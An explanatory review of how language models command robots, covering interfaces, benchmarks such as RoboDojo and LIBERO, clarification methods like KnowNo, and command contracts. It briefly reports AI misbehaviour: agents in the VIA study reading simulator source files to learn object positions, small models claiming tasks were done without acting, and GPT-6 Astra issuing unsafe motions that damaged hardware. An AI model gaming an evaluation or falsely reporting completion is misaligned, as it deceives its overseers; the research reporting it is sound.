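*Plain-language subtasks* can include any condition, which makes them look like the most expressive level, but a condition affects the robot's movement only if the VLA has learned to respond to it. Otherwise, "pick up the far plate without touching the blue mug" may produce the same movement as "pick up the far plate".

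### "Leave my coffee" in two sets of commands

Suppose the reasoning layer has worked out that "my coffee" means the blue mug. With named skills, it calls `pick_up("near plate")` and `put_down("counter")`, then the same pair for the far plate, the glass and the white mug. It follows "Leave my coffee" by issuing no command that mentions the blue mug, and a person can confirm that in a few seconds by reading the log.

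The weakness is that the motor layer gets no information about the coffee either. If the pick-up skill lifts the far plate straight up, the rim catches the overhanging handle of the blue mug and spills the coffee, yet every command in the log still looks right. A builder could add an argument, as in `pick_up("far plate", avoid="blue mug")`, but then someone has to write or train a skill that acts on it.

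With gripper motions, the same three words affect nearly every command for the far plate:

1. Rise to 30 cm above the table.
2. Cross at that height to the side of the plate away from the mug.
3. Turn the wrist until the fingers line up with the rim.
4. Go down and close the gripper.
5. Slide the plate sideways until its rim is clear of the handle.
6. Lift it and carry it to the counter.

The fifth command does what the skill couldn't express, but the reasoning layer must now work out the correct physical distances from camera images. In the interface Zhang and colleagues used, the model sets only where each motion ends. Software plans how the joints get there but doesn't guarantee that the arm will avoid obstacles, so the model must add intermediate points itself. It can read the joint angles but can't command them, so it can't instruct the arm to keep its elbow in.

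Oversight also gets harder, because someone reading a log of coordinates can't tell at a glance whether the coffee is safe. Zhang and colleagues had the model attach a note to each motion explaining the reason for it. The notes help a reader but have no effect on the arm. The researchers also recorded a failure much like the one in the kitchen, in which a model stacking blocks knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block.

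### Anthropic's comparison of control methods

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) compares these levels most directly. Twelve language models from five providers, none with special robot training, controlled the same robot bodies through several kinds of command.

The clearest contrast comes from a simulated four-legged robot with 12 powered joints. All the models struggled when they set the motor commands themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the robot balanced but couldn't make it stand up. When the models wrote Python programs to do the balancing, several kept the robot balanced for nearly two seconds, about as long as the test ran. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 were far behind the best Claude models when driving the motors directly, but their programs were about as good, so testing at only one level would have given a misleading ranking.

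In another set of tests, the models steered a ready-made walking controller by setting speeds and turns. Claude Mythos Preview did best, with a combined score of 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks. Models could walk to a visible target or through a simple course but failed when they had to keep track of where they were. On a real robot in an office, Opus 4.6 saw a small trash can, reasoned that it was out of the way because it was to the left of a crosshair drawn on the camera image, and walked into it. The robot got a leg caught and dragged the can for a couple of metres. The controller had carried out Opus's commands, so a better one would not have helped unless it also avoided obstacles.

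The hardest body was a humanoid with 29 joints. No model got it up from the floor even once.

For manipulation, the models controlled a robot arm in kitchen scenes from LIBERO, with tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. They sent gripper motions and received images and force readings, but not the positions of objects. In 200 trials per model, success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, and Mythos Preview scored highest. MolmoAct, a VLA, scored 86% on the same benchmark, according to Understanding Robots. The language models often touched the right object but then failed to grasp it or lost it on the way. They succeeded far more often when they supervised MolmoAct than when they controlled the arm directly.

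Berman and colleagues then tried to find out what was limiting the gripper motions. Adding depth maps and coloured outlines of objects made little difference. A pointing tool helped more. It placed a small red X on the gripper's camera image, which the model could move around to check what object was at each spot and how far away it was. On a subset of ten tasks, Mythos Preview went from 3 successes in 50 trials (6%) to 16 (32%). A compass reading gave walking robots a similar boost. The models apparently recognised the plate and the stove but couldn't judge exactly where they were relative to the gripper. A builder can fix part of that problem by changing what the interface sends to the model, without changing the model or the motors.

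The models were also too slow to balance a legged robot in real time. That would take about 83 commands a second, at least 200 times more than the 0.2 to 0.4 they managed even without reasoning before each answer. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulated physics while each model produced its next command to a legged robot. The balancing results show what the models could do if they were fast enough, but a real robot would have fallen over before the second command. The arm didn't need the pause, because a fixed arm holds its position while it waits.

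### Direct control by GPT-6 Astra

Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which made the manipulation results out of date. Robocurve, an independent robotics evaluator, tests whether a model can place a block in a bowl by controlling the arm directly. Its co-founder, Jay Chooi, told Understanding Robots that the success rate rose from 5% with Anthropic's Fable 5 to 95% with Astra. The jump shows that direct control had begun to work, but this is one of the easiest manipulation tasks, so the result doesn't show much about whether it works on harder ones.

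RoboDojo is a harder test, with 42 simulated tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot. Zhang and colleagues ran Astra on each task 50 times through their 14-number command. It succeeded in 22.48% of trials, ahead of all 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard at the time, the best of which scored 19.34%. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 0.88% with the same commands and underlying software, so the difference came from the model. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, a better interface had helped an unchanged model.

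The average hides a sharp split, which shows up in a comparison with DM0.5, the best of the trained policies.

| RoboDojo category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

Astra's lead comes from tasks that depend on understanding the request. In one task based on mahjong, it correctly chose the tile that matched the opponent's play but never completed the task in 50 attempts. The best trained policy completed it 90% of the time. Such a system can interpret a request correctly and translate it into suitable commands, yet still fail in the last few centimetres of movement.

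The comparison somewhat favours Astra, because Zhang and colleagues gave it a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the trained policies didn't have. They also tried Astra on real robots, but stopped after it repeatedly issued unsafe motions. Some of these damaged hardware, though nobody was hurt.

In October, Zhou, Hou and colleagues gave Astra more help, including camera measurements and recorded demonstrations, and it reached 26.92% on RoboDojo over 420 trials. It scored 83.5% on LIBERO-Plus, which varies the lighting, camera angle and layout of LIBERO's scenes. This isn't directly comparable with the 5.5% from July, because the earlier models had no demonstrations, but that help is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Astra remained weak elsewhere. It succeeded 19% of the time on a humanoid with many-jointed hands instead of simple grippers, compared with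 60.5% for the best trained policy. It scored 11.1% on new tasks that require exact turning and alignment, and 40% on real robots, where it had no demonstrations.

In one of these tests, Astra failed at planning movement when it had to open a drawer and put a bowl inside. It opened the drawer correctly, but the drawer then blocked the arm from reaching the bowl. The plan was fine as two subtasks. A model that commands gripper motions also has to predict where its actions will leave the furniture.

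The information the interface sent to the model still mattered for Astra, though not in quite the same way as for the Claude models. On four hard LIBERO-Plus tasks, Astra succeeded in 47.5% of trials with camera images alone. Adding a tool for looking up the exact position of a chosen point gave 60%, no better than telling Astra the camera's position and lens settings, while a full depth map gave 67.5%. With 40 trials per condition, the smaller of these gaps could be chance. Touch data had a larger effect. On five contact-heavy tasks, Astra succeeded in 14% of trials with images alone, 30% with pictures from touch sensors added, and 50% when the same sensor readings came as written force values. Written values are therefore probably the better way to help a language model notice problems such as a jammed plug.

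The two studies found opposite effects from demonstrations. Zhou, Hou and colleagues found that a full demonstration, with images, written steps and the recorded motions, raised success from 64% to 86% on five tasks. In the RoboDojo tests by Zhang and colleagues, one demonstration from a different layout of the same task lowered success from 22.9% to 17.9% with images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% with text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Astra may have copied distances that didn't fit the new scene, but they didn't test this.

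Whether direct control beats using a VLA depends on the VLA, because a poor one can get in the way of a strong reasoning layer. The robotics company Galbot compared the two approaches from the same starting positions in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). Astra either set the gripper motions itself or reviewed and corrected movements that π0.5 proposed. On ten RoboDojo tasks, direct control succeeded in 13 of 50 trials and the combination in 24. On RoboLab, a set of mostly simple pick-and-place tasks, direct control succeeded 49 times and the combination 46. The π0.5 version in the RoboDojo test had trained on those tasks, while the one in the RoboLab test hadn't and succeeded only 18 times on its own. With many-jointed hands, Astra needed a VLA to handle finger contacts, and average scores were 16.6 out of 100 for direct control and 61.6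 for the combination.

### The cost in time

Direct control takes minutes to do what a trained policy does in seconds. In tests by Zhou, Hou and colleagues, Astra took an average of 7.82 minutes per LIBERO-Plus trial, about nine times as long as a family of trained policies. A RoboDojo trial took 28.43 minutes, and some tasks on real robots took around 20 minutes. Understanding Robots reports a larger gap in an example from Robocurve, where Claude Opus 5 took seven minutes to put a block in a paper-covered bowl and a specialised model took seven seconds.

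Most of this time is spent waiting for the model. Berman and colleagues found that a typical answer took 5 to 15 seconds with an image or two and no reasoning, and 15 to 60 seconds at high reasoning settings. At this level of detail, reasoning made no major difference to how well the Claude models manipulated objects. By contrast, in Google DeepMind's long tasks, it helped to let a small Gemini model reason before it chose a command for a VLA. Reasoning may be more useful for choosing the next step than for judging a distance of two centimetres.

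The delay is too long for walking. The Galbot team had Astra supply detailed motion targets for a humanoid on an obstacle course. A 30-second run took 250 calls to the model at an average of 39.86 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours of computing, again with the physics paused. None of the five attempts reached the goal. Faster chips alone would not have fixed this, because the motion was unreliable even when Astra had all the time it needed.

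A slow arm just takes longer to finish if nothing around it changes, but people do change things. If someone says "not that one" while the gripper is descending, a model that answers only after each motion can't react until the motion ends. Shorter motions give it more chances to react but require more calls to the model, and each call adds seconds. A builder who uses direct control around people therefore needs a stop command that bypasses the model.

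### Checking a motion before making it

With ordinary direct control, the model learns that a target was wrong only after the arm has moved there. *VIA* (Visual Interface Agent; Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lets the model find out before the arm moves, by giving coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex a virtual gripper that appears on top of the robot's view of the real scene. These agents are language models that work in a loop with software tools.

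To open a drawer, the agent first looks at the scene. It can hover over a point to check that it has found the handle and to read the depth there. Clicking on the handle moves the virtual gripper near it, and further commands shift or rotate the gripper by small amounts. After each adjustment the agent gets a new picture. The real arm stays still until the agent calls `execute_waypoint`, which moves the arm to the chosen position. The agent then looks at the result and repeats the process.

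The VIA experiments covered six simulated tasks, with ten trials of each task for every model. VIA's success rate rose from 38% with Terra 5.6 to 73% with Sol 5.6 and 100% with Astra, all OpenAI models running in Codex. With Claude models in Claude Code, it rose from 43% with Sonnet 5 to 85% with Fable 5. In a comparison condition, agents had the same images and motor software but had to commit each motion without a preview. Most did poorly, but Astra still succeeded 93% of the time.

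So the preview helped most with models that couldn't place the gripper reliably by themselves, while for Astra it added perhaps four successes in 60. Builders who can't afford the strongest model, or can't send their camera images to its provider, have the most to gain from the preview.

VIA also worked on a real wheeled robot, where Astra completed 24 of 25 trials. The tasks included folding a towel, wiping a mark off a table and pulling a lamp chain. In the single failure, the gripper reached for the lamp's stem instead of the chain, which was the same silver colour. This 96% success rate is much higher than the 40% that Zhou, Hou and colleagues measured on real robots, but the tasks and robots differed, so the preview may not explain the difference.

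The virtual gripper might also let people catch mistakes before the robot moves, though Hu, Gao and colleagues did not test this use. A person watching the screen could object if the blue fingers overlapped the coffee mug, which is far easier to see in a picture than to work out from coordinates. However, the picture shows where the motion ends but not the route. VIA's simple controller doesn't avoid collisions, so the forearm could still knock the mug off the table on its way to a target that looked safe. VIA also suits only static scenes, because the agents remain slow.

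Some agents tried to read the simulator's source files to find the objects' exact positions, so the researchers blocked access to files. Anyone testing a robot through a general-purpose agent should check what the agent can access besides the robot.

### How many tools to offer

VIA's commands reach the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools. MCP doesn't specify how to divide a robot's abilities into tools, so a builder could offer ten narrow tools or a single `robot` tool that takes the action as an argument.

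In *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark*, Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues (2026) varied how they divided functions among tools while keeping the functions the same. In one scenario, a night security routine for a smart home takes eight calls with eight single-purpose tools, which do things like change one device's settings or read one sensor. The same routine takes three calls with four broader tools for checking status, acting, configuring and analysing. They also tested a pair of tools, one for reading and one for making changes, and a single tool for everything.

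Across 8,748 runs, models completed 49% of tasks with four tools and 42% with eight to ten. With a single tool they completed only 36%, and in 28% of those runs the model never called it. Some of these models just reported that they had finished. Models struggled most with filling in the arguments correctly, which they did about twice as accurately with four tools as with eight to ten.

None of these tasks was physical. The tools ran on mock servers that returned fixed responses, and "robotics" was one of nine simulated subject areas, with an average completion rate of 24%. The result therefore provides little evidence about how finely to divide a physical movement such as a grasp. The nine models were small, with at most 20.9 billion parameters, because the researchers wanted models that run on local hardware. This makes the result most relevant to a robot with a small on-board model, such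 as a backup for when the cloud connection fails. It suggests giving that model a few tools, each built around a task and with clear arguments, rather than a single tool that does everything.

### One robot, three kinds of command

Toloka, a data company, ran its own small test of three of the levels on one real two-armed robot. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, kept the robot's controller fixed and changed only the layer above it. Each test used 20 scenes.

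In the simpler test, the robot had to put one object in one container. A program that Astra wrote, which used a separate model to find the objects, succeeded in 60% of scenes. When Astra instead chose from predefined movements using text descriptions, it succeeded in 25%. The harder test had three objects and two containers, and the request named which object should go where. The program's success rate fell to 30%. When Astra set the motions directly from camera images, it succeeded 90% of the time, and each attempt cost about $5.

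The program was good at finding the named object, so it usually acted on what the person had asked for. It failed on shapes that nobody had planned for, such as clamps. Predefined movements scored low even though named skills are supposed to be the easy level. These skills are easy to call, but one that doesn't fit the object will fail even if the reasoning layer chose it sensibly. The test covered 20 scenes and one company's set of skills, so the exact percentages could easily differ elsewhere.

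A builder can use different levels for different parts of the robot's work. Balance and walking belong in a dedicated controller, since Astra couldn't do them reliably even with the physics paused. Fine finger work needs a trained policy for the same reason. For lifting and placing ordinary objects, skills are fast and easy to read, and gripper motions can be a slow fallback when no skill fits.

Before settling on the commands, designers should take a sample of real requests and mark where each condition would be handled. To follow "Leave my coffee", the robot needs either an argument such as `avoid` that the motor layer applies, or permission for the reasoning layer to switch to gripper motions when a mug handle is over the plate. If it has neither, it should ask the person to move the mug.

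## Working out what the person wants

None of these commands help if the reasoning layer has the wrong goal. People rarely state the whole goal, and they leave out more as the job gets bigger.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 people videos of 15 manipulation tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person. The researchers split each task into events, and each event into an action, an object and a destination. For tasks with one event, people wrote 9.1 words on average and covered 95% of these parts. For tasks with three or more events, they wrote only 15.8 words and covered 74%. They stated 27% outright and left the listener to work out the other 47% from the scene.

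"Clear the table but leave my coffee" fits this pattern. Two plates, a glass and the white mug have to go to the counter. That makes four events, each with an action, an object and a destination, for twelve parts in total. "Clear" gives the four actions and a look at the table gives the four objects, but the sentence doesn't give a destination, so the request covers 8 of the 12 parts. This way of counting also can't include "leave my coffee", because leaving a mug alone isn't an event.

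Besides identifying the objects and filling in what the words imply, the reasoning layer has to track what must not change and decide whether the person requested anything. *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) includes the example "I'm thirsty". This is probably a request when said to a robot, but it may only be a remark when said to a friend.

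It helps to write the results down. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues, 2026) describes CLUE, a system in which a language model keeps a record of the goal, confirmed objects, suspected objects and open questions. A kitchen robot's record would also need an entry for things that must stay as they are, since the blue mug won't appear on a list of objects to move.

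### Too literal or too inventive

A robot that takes an instruction too literally follows the wording but misses the purpose. Told to clear the table, it might stack the plates on the floor. CLUE made this kind of mistake when asked for something to carry a robot outside. It suggested a packing box instead of the correct answer, a cart. A box can hold a robot but doesn't make it easier to move.

The opposite error is to fill a gap in an instruction with a goal the person never had, such as throwing away the newspaper because the table looks tidier without it. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* that models often do this. They paired photographs with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply act on. Some referred to an object that wasn't there, some fitted several objects, and others depended on a preference the robot couldn't know, such as "Hand me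 my favorite drink".

The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back or asked for clarification on 39.0% of the instructions, and the worst did so on 9.2%. Even Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 did so on only 16.5%. On average, the models held back 41.3% of the time when an object was missing, but only 2.6% of the time when several objects fitted the description.

Yeke and colleagues also sorted the failures of one model, GPT-5.4. In 964 cases it picked one plausible target without asking, and in 430 it made up a target that the picture didn't support. In another 110 it treated a personal preference as something visible, for example by choosing a "favorite" drink by looking at the cans. A person watching the robot might see a smooth, confident movement in all these cases. More reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models hold back less, possibly because it helped them find workarounds.

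When the prompt included a written policy on when to hold back, with examples, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6's score rose from 18.2% to 93.6% on a subset of 1,000 tasks. Much of the original failure came from the original prompt not presenting holding back as an option. But every instruction in the benchmark calls for holding back, so a robot that asked about everything would score 100%. *SG-CoT* (2026) uses a more balanced measure, in which the robot gets credit for asking about ambiguous requests but must carry out the right actions to get credit on clear ones.

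Prompting a model to infer more from context might have prevented the packing-box mistake, but it could also lead the model to invent more goals. Prompting it to follow the instruction literally risks more mistakes like the packing-box one. Asking the person a question avoids both errors but interrupts them.

### How KnowNo decides when to ask

A model's confidence is a poor guide to when it should ask, because language models can be confidently wrong. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, dealt with this by checking the model's confidence against examples with known answers. Their method, KnowNo, has four steps:

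1. The language model receives the request and a text description of the scene, and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. Software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives each letter is that option's score. Scoring single letters avoids a bias that comes from comparing sentences of different lengths.
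3. KnowNo keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person.

The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns scores into sets of answers with a known error rate. The builder collects $N$ example scenarios and labels the right option $y_i$ in each. If $\hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$ is the score the model gave to the right option in scenario $x_i$, then

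$$\kappa_i = 1 - \hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$$

measures how badly the model did. The builder chooses a tolerated error rate $\epsilon$, sorts the $\kappa_i$ from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$. Call it $\hat q$. For a new scenario $x$, KnowNo keeps the set

$$C(x) = \{\, y : \hat f(x)_y \ge 1 - \hat q \,\},$$

and the guarantee is that the right option $y^*$ is in the set often enough:

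$$P\big(y^* \in C(x)\big) \ge 1 - \epsilon.$$

If the new scenario comes from the same source as the examples, its $\kappa$ is equally likely to take any position in the ranking, so it falls at or below the chosen position with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. This holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate.

### Two mugs and a threshold

Suppose a builder has 99 labelled scenarios and tolerates errors in 10% of cases. The builder uses the 90th smallest $\kappa$, because $(99 + 1) \times 0.9 = 90$. If that value is 0.70, the threshold is $1 - 0.70 = 0.30$. The plates and the glass are already on the counter, and the scene description lists a blue mug and a white mug but not their contents.

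| Option | Score | Reaches 0.30? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Take the white mug to the counter | 0.58 | Yes |
| B. Take the blue mug to the counter | 0.34 | Yes |
| C. Take both mugs | 0.05 | No |
| D. Leave both mugs | 0.02 | No |
| E. An option not listed here | 0.01 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which mug to take. If the builder tolerated 20% errors instead, the threshold would come from the 80th smallest $\kappa$. Suppose that value is 0.55, which gives a threshold of 0.45. Only option A would remain, and the robot would take the white mug without asking. A better description could also make the question unnecessary. If it mentioned that the blue mug is half full and the white one is empty, the score for A might rise to 0.93, and A alone would pass either threshold.

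### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over many requests, including those where the person helps, so the robot may be right less often when it acts alone. If it asks for help with half of its requests and all the errors fall in the other half, it gets one in five of those wrong.

The guarantee also depends on four assumptions. New scenarios have to resemble the examples, so a threshold set using examples of breakfast tables may fail at a dinner party. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which uses a related method to translate instructions into formal logic, states that its guarantee doesn't hold when the scenarios change in this way. The text description has to include the relevant objects, because the model can't ask about a mug that isn't in it. The person has to answer correctly, and the robot has to be able to carry out the chosen step.

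The last assumption did not always hold when Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a real robot in an office kitchen. They aimed for an acceptable plan in 85% of trials, and the robot chose one in 87% but completed the task in only 76%. It asked for help in 67% of trials, compared with 81% under a simpler rule that led to equally good plans. A robot that never asked for help completed 51% of the tasks.

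Meeting the guarantee can also require the robot to ask many questions. In a food-sorting test with several steps per trial, KnowNo completed 74% of trials against a target of 75%, but asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. When the researchers replaced the kitchen robot's language model with GPT-3.5, whose scores were skewed towards options D and E, planning still met the target, but that robot's help rate rose to 86%. A weak model can meet the guarantee by asking almost every time. Today's models would probably need to ask less, but the builder would have to recalibrate the threshold for each one.

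### Which question, and how many

KnowNo decides when to ask but gives little thought to whether the question is easy to answer. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, choose the feature that best separates the candidates. They calculate

$$IG(a) = H(C) - H(C \mid a),$$

where $H(C)$ is the uncertainty about which candidate the person means and $H(C \mid a)$ is the uncertainty left after an answer about feature $a$. With four equally likely mugs, the uncertainty is 2 bits. If all four have different colours, a question about colour removes both bits. If two are large and two are small, a question about size removes only one. When features tie, the method picks the one people find easiest to remember. A survey of 1,200 people ranked printed text and colour high, and material and size low.

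The system produces questions like "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?" After one answer, it identified the right object 88.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% when the model wrote the question freely. The test used photographs and online volunteers, and included only scenes that one good question could resolve. A robot in a messy room would probably do worse.

Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, counted the questions a robot asked over whole tasks in simulated homes. The robot had to fetch one particular object after a request like "Bring the cup", when there might be several cups in different rooms. They trained a small model by trial and error, using rewards from another language model for useful questions. They call the result a VLA, but it is a reasoning layer, because it chooses among 116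 ready-made skills that always work.

| Model | What it receives | Success in new homes | Success on harder ambiguities | Questions asked in new homes, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with examples | Complete, correct text description | 96.2% | 94.7% | 2.3 times |
| GPT-4o with examples | Text description of what the robot has found so far | 61.8% | 49.2% | 3.2 times |
| GPT-4o | Labelled camera images | 25.2% | 19.8% | 1.9 times |
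| Small model trained on recorded solutions | Camera images | 48.2% | 34.1% | 1.5 times |
| Small model trained with rewards | Camera images | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 times |

The model with the best results from camera images asked more than twice as many questions as it needed to. When Ramrakhya and colleagues penalised extra questions more strictly, the success rate fell, so a builder has to weigh fewer interruptions against more correct results. The robot could only ask yes-or-no questions, so it might need three to single out one of four cups, while a single "which one" question of the kind Terashima and colleagues use could be enough.

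Some requests have too many possible outcomes to list as options. Given "tidy the desk up", *CLARA* (Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues, 2026) asks where things should go, then shows the person a generated picture of the finished desk to confirm. Six people rated how well the picture matched their intention at 2.90 out of 5, compared with 1.40 for Gemini 2.0, which didn't ask and sometimes added objects nobody had requested. Gemini's rating rose to 2.97 when it was given the answers CLARA had collected, so the improvement came from the questions rather than from how CLARA draws its pictures. However, the test used early-2025 models, no robot moved anything, and even the best ratings were mediocre.

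### Looking before asking

A robot can answer some questions by going to look. In one of CLUE's tests, a Spot robot had to find a barrel with hazardous contents. It searched its map for possible barrels and ruled one out after looking at it up close. Then it pulled the tarps off the other two and read the signs underneath.

CLUE succeeded on 13 of 15 such tasks, with one attempt at each. A version that relied on its first map search succeeded on only three, and it usually failed because it went to the wrong object and stopped. A robot with step-by-step instructions succeeded on 14. Looking around takes time, and CLUE averaged 223 seconds per task, compared with 115 for the version that relied on its first search.

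Yeke and colleagues counted 287 of GPT-5.4's plans as failures because they involved searching for a missing object and then acting. CLUE's results suggest that searching is often the right response for a robot that can move, provided it checks what it has found before going on. In *Take That for Me* (2025), the robot handles requests about things out of view in a sensible order, first trying to identify the object itself and asking only if that fails.

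In the kitchen, the robot could look into both mugs before asking anyone, but it can't tell by looking whether the person has finished with the newspaper.

### Memory, speakers and changes of mind

A robot can sometimes use its memory instead of asking a question. HomeBody found a person's medicine using images it had stored while exploring, and *Seeing Isn't Resolving* (2026) uses earlier conversation to decide which object an ambiguous instruction refers to. If someone said "I'll have the blue mug" ten minutes ago, the robot should be able to use that to work out which mug they mean.

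To understand "my coffee", the robot also needs to know who is speaking. Moncada-Ramirez, Ruiz-Sarmiento and Gonzalez-Jimenez (2026), in *Human-Robot Interaction in GenAI Architectures via the Agent-Client Protocol*, adapted a standard from coding tools to connect people's devices to a robot's reasoning layer. The adapted standard can check each device's credentials and keep the history of a session. That works for someone typing on their own tablet, but if two people are talking to the robot in the same room, a login doesn't identify which of them said "my". The builder would need to add another way to identify the speaker, such as voice recognition.

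People also change their minds while the robot is working. Suppose the robot has moved two plates when the person says, "Actually, I'm done with the coffee too." The plates are still finished and the glass and white mug still need to be carried, but the robot should now also carry the blue mug, which it was supposed to leave alone. It might forget the glass if it treats the sentence as a new request, and it would be following an outdated goal if it ignored the sentence.

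*HODAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reasoning layer that keeps listening while the robot moves and decides whether to ignore what it hears, answer it, start a new plan or interrupt the current one. Its memory holds the overall goal, a list of finished and unfinished subtasks, and the most recent actions and their results. In 164 simulated service visits, mostly guided walks to several places, HODAgent both completed the task and gave satisfactory service 91.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% for a simpler loop using the same language model. With a second model, the rates were 84.8% and 75.0%.

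Only 15 of the 164 cases included an interruption during movement, and in those the person later asked the robot to resume the same trip. The overall scores therefore provide little evidence about corrections that change the goal. HODAgent completed 63.3% of full tasks on a real humanoid.

A person sometimes needs to correct a robot before the reasoning layer has finished. In the tests by Moncada-Ramirez and colleagues, one cycle of interaction took 36.9 seconds on average, mostly because of the language model and the robot's movement. Their system has a separate cancel command that halts both the reasoning and the robot, so the person can stop the robot first and explain afterwards.

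### What a separate layer adds, and what it can't see

A VLA that receives the person's words directly has to do all this interpretation itself. Xu and Wu gave π0.5 the same 120 simulated tasks in different wordings. It succeeded 38.0% of the time when the instruction stated every action, object and destination. Success dropped only slightly, to 35.2%, when the instruction described objects by appearance or position, but fell to 22.8% when it gave only the purpose. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) reports that π0.5 had a similar problem with "Put the apple away", moving its arm at random without aiming for the apple.

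Part of that drop comes from instructions that leave out necessary information. In one of Xu and Wu's examples, the wording for putting a banana in a bowl was "I want to clear the table", and even a person might not have guessed the bowl. A reasoning layer could fill in a likely destination or ask for one. It could also send the steps one at a time, which helped even when the instructions were already complete. For π0-FAST, a related VLA, this raised success from 8.2% to 19.5%. Xu and Wu didn't test a reasoning layer, so their results show how much success rates could improve, but not how much of that improvement a real reasoning layer would achieve.

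A robot doesn't need separate layers to ask questions. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) describes a VLA that holds a conversation, forms a clearer instruction from the answers, and then acts on it. But with a separate reasoning layer, the builder can add memory, or a rule for when to ask, without retraining the part that moves the robot.

The disadvantage is that the reasoning layer may not get enough information about the scene to interpret the request. In the simulated homes, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 96.2% to 61.8% when its text description covered only what the robot had found so far. Ravichandran and colleagues also tested a system that described every object in advance and then searched those descriptions. It succeeded on only two of nine tasks, partly because descriptions written before the task was known often left out details it required.

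Omissions from a summary also affect whether the robot asks a question. If the description mentions two mugs but not the coffee, the robot may ask something it could have answered by looking. If the description mentions only the blue mug, the robot has no apparent reason to ask and may carry the coffee away. An image taken before the person poured their coffee could cause the same mistake. The reasoning layer should therefore get a fresh image before it commits to an object, and be able to request a closer look.

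## Passing commands on without changing their meaning

Suppose the reasoning layer has the right goal, which is to move the far plate to the counter and leave the blue mug where it is. The arm can't act on that goal until something turns it into a command the motor layer accepts. The meaning can change at this step even when each layer works properly by itself.

### The parts of a command

The reasoning layer needs a list of actions the body can perform. It picks an action and fills in the parameters, each with a type, such as an object in view, a distance in metres, or a choice of left or right hand. Types let software reject `pick_up("quickly")` before anything moves. They don't catch a value that has the right type but isn't what the person meant, such as the name of the wrong mug.

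Numbers also need a unit and a reference point. In *HITCH* (2026), a vision-language model operates a Unitree G1 humanoid with one call per turn, which either measures something in the scene or moves the body. Positions are in metres, relative to the latest observation. In *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026), the low-level controller works with the position of the wrist, but the fingertips touch the object. The system therefore uses the midpoint between the fingertips in its image markings, position reports and commands. Otherwise the gripper could miss by the distance between wrist and fingertips.

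The system then translates the command into a form the motor layer accepts. For a named skill, software looks up the matching function and calls it. For a VLA, much of the work is choosing the wording. Xu and Wu collected the sentence patterns that recur in a VLA's training data and phrased each command to match. Even with every action and object stated, grouping movements under one verb lowered π0.5's success rate by 7.6 percentage points, and a collective phrase like "all the yellow objects" lowered it by 10.4. "Take the dishes to the counter" should therefore become one command per dish. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) defines a VLA as reliable only on short, concrete instructions about things in view.

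The motor layer then has to report whether it accepts the command and, later, what the result was. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*, logged 1,783 commands on a Unitree G1. In 855 cases, nearly half, the robot received the command but was in the wrong state to carry it out, for example seated when the command was to walk. A reasoning layer that assumes every command runs would plan its next step as if the robot had carried it out. Even when the motor layer reports that a movement has finished, the movement may not have succeeded.

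### A contract between deciding and doing

*PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built around this boundary. An agent layer decides what to do, and a runtime layer works out how to do it. The two layers run as separate programs and communicate through text files that a person can read. The agent layer cannot send raw commands to the hardware.

One file lists the available methods, with the observations each one needs and the kind of action it produces. Another lists the robots, with their sensors, the actions they accept and their limits. For each piece of work, the agent layer writes a *session*, which works like a contract. A session for the far plate might look like this:

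| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Far plate on the counter by the sink |
| Method | A VLA that picks up and places objects |
| Robot | The kitchen robot |
| Preconditions | Gripper empty, plate in view |
| Execution limit | Two minutes |
| Acceptance criteria | Plate on the counter; blue mug upright and still on the table |

A supervisor program receives the session and checks whether the robot and the VLA can work together. The robot's cameras must supply the images the VLA needs, and the robot and VLA must use compatible coordinates and control rates. If they don't meet these requirements, the supervisor rejects the session before it gets access to the robot. Otherwise, the supervisor lists the operations the session may use.

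While the arm moves, *action bridges* translate the VLA's output into the robot's format. They convert coordinates and units, put the joints in the right order and rescale the gripper values. A bridge must reject a malformed or incomplete command rather than guess how to repair it. Safety checks then validate the command. At the end, the runtime layer writes the evidence back to the file, and a separate verifier compares it with the acceptance criteria.

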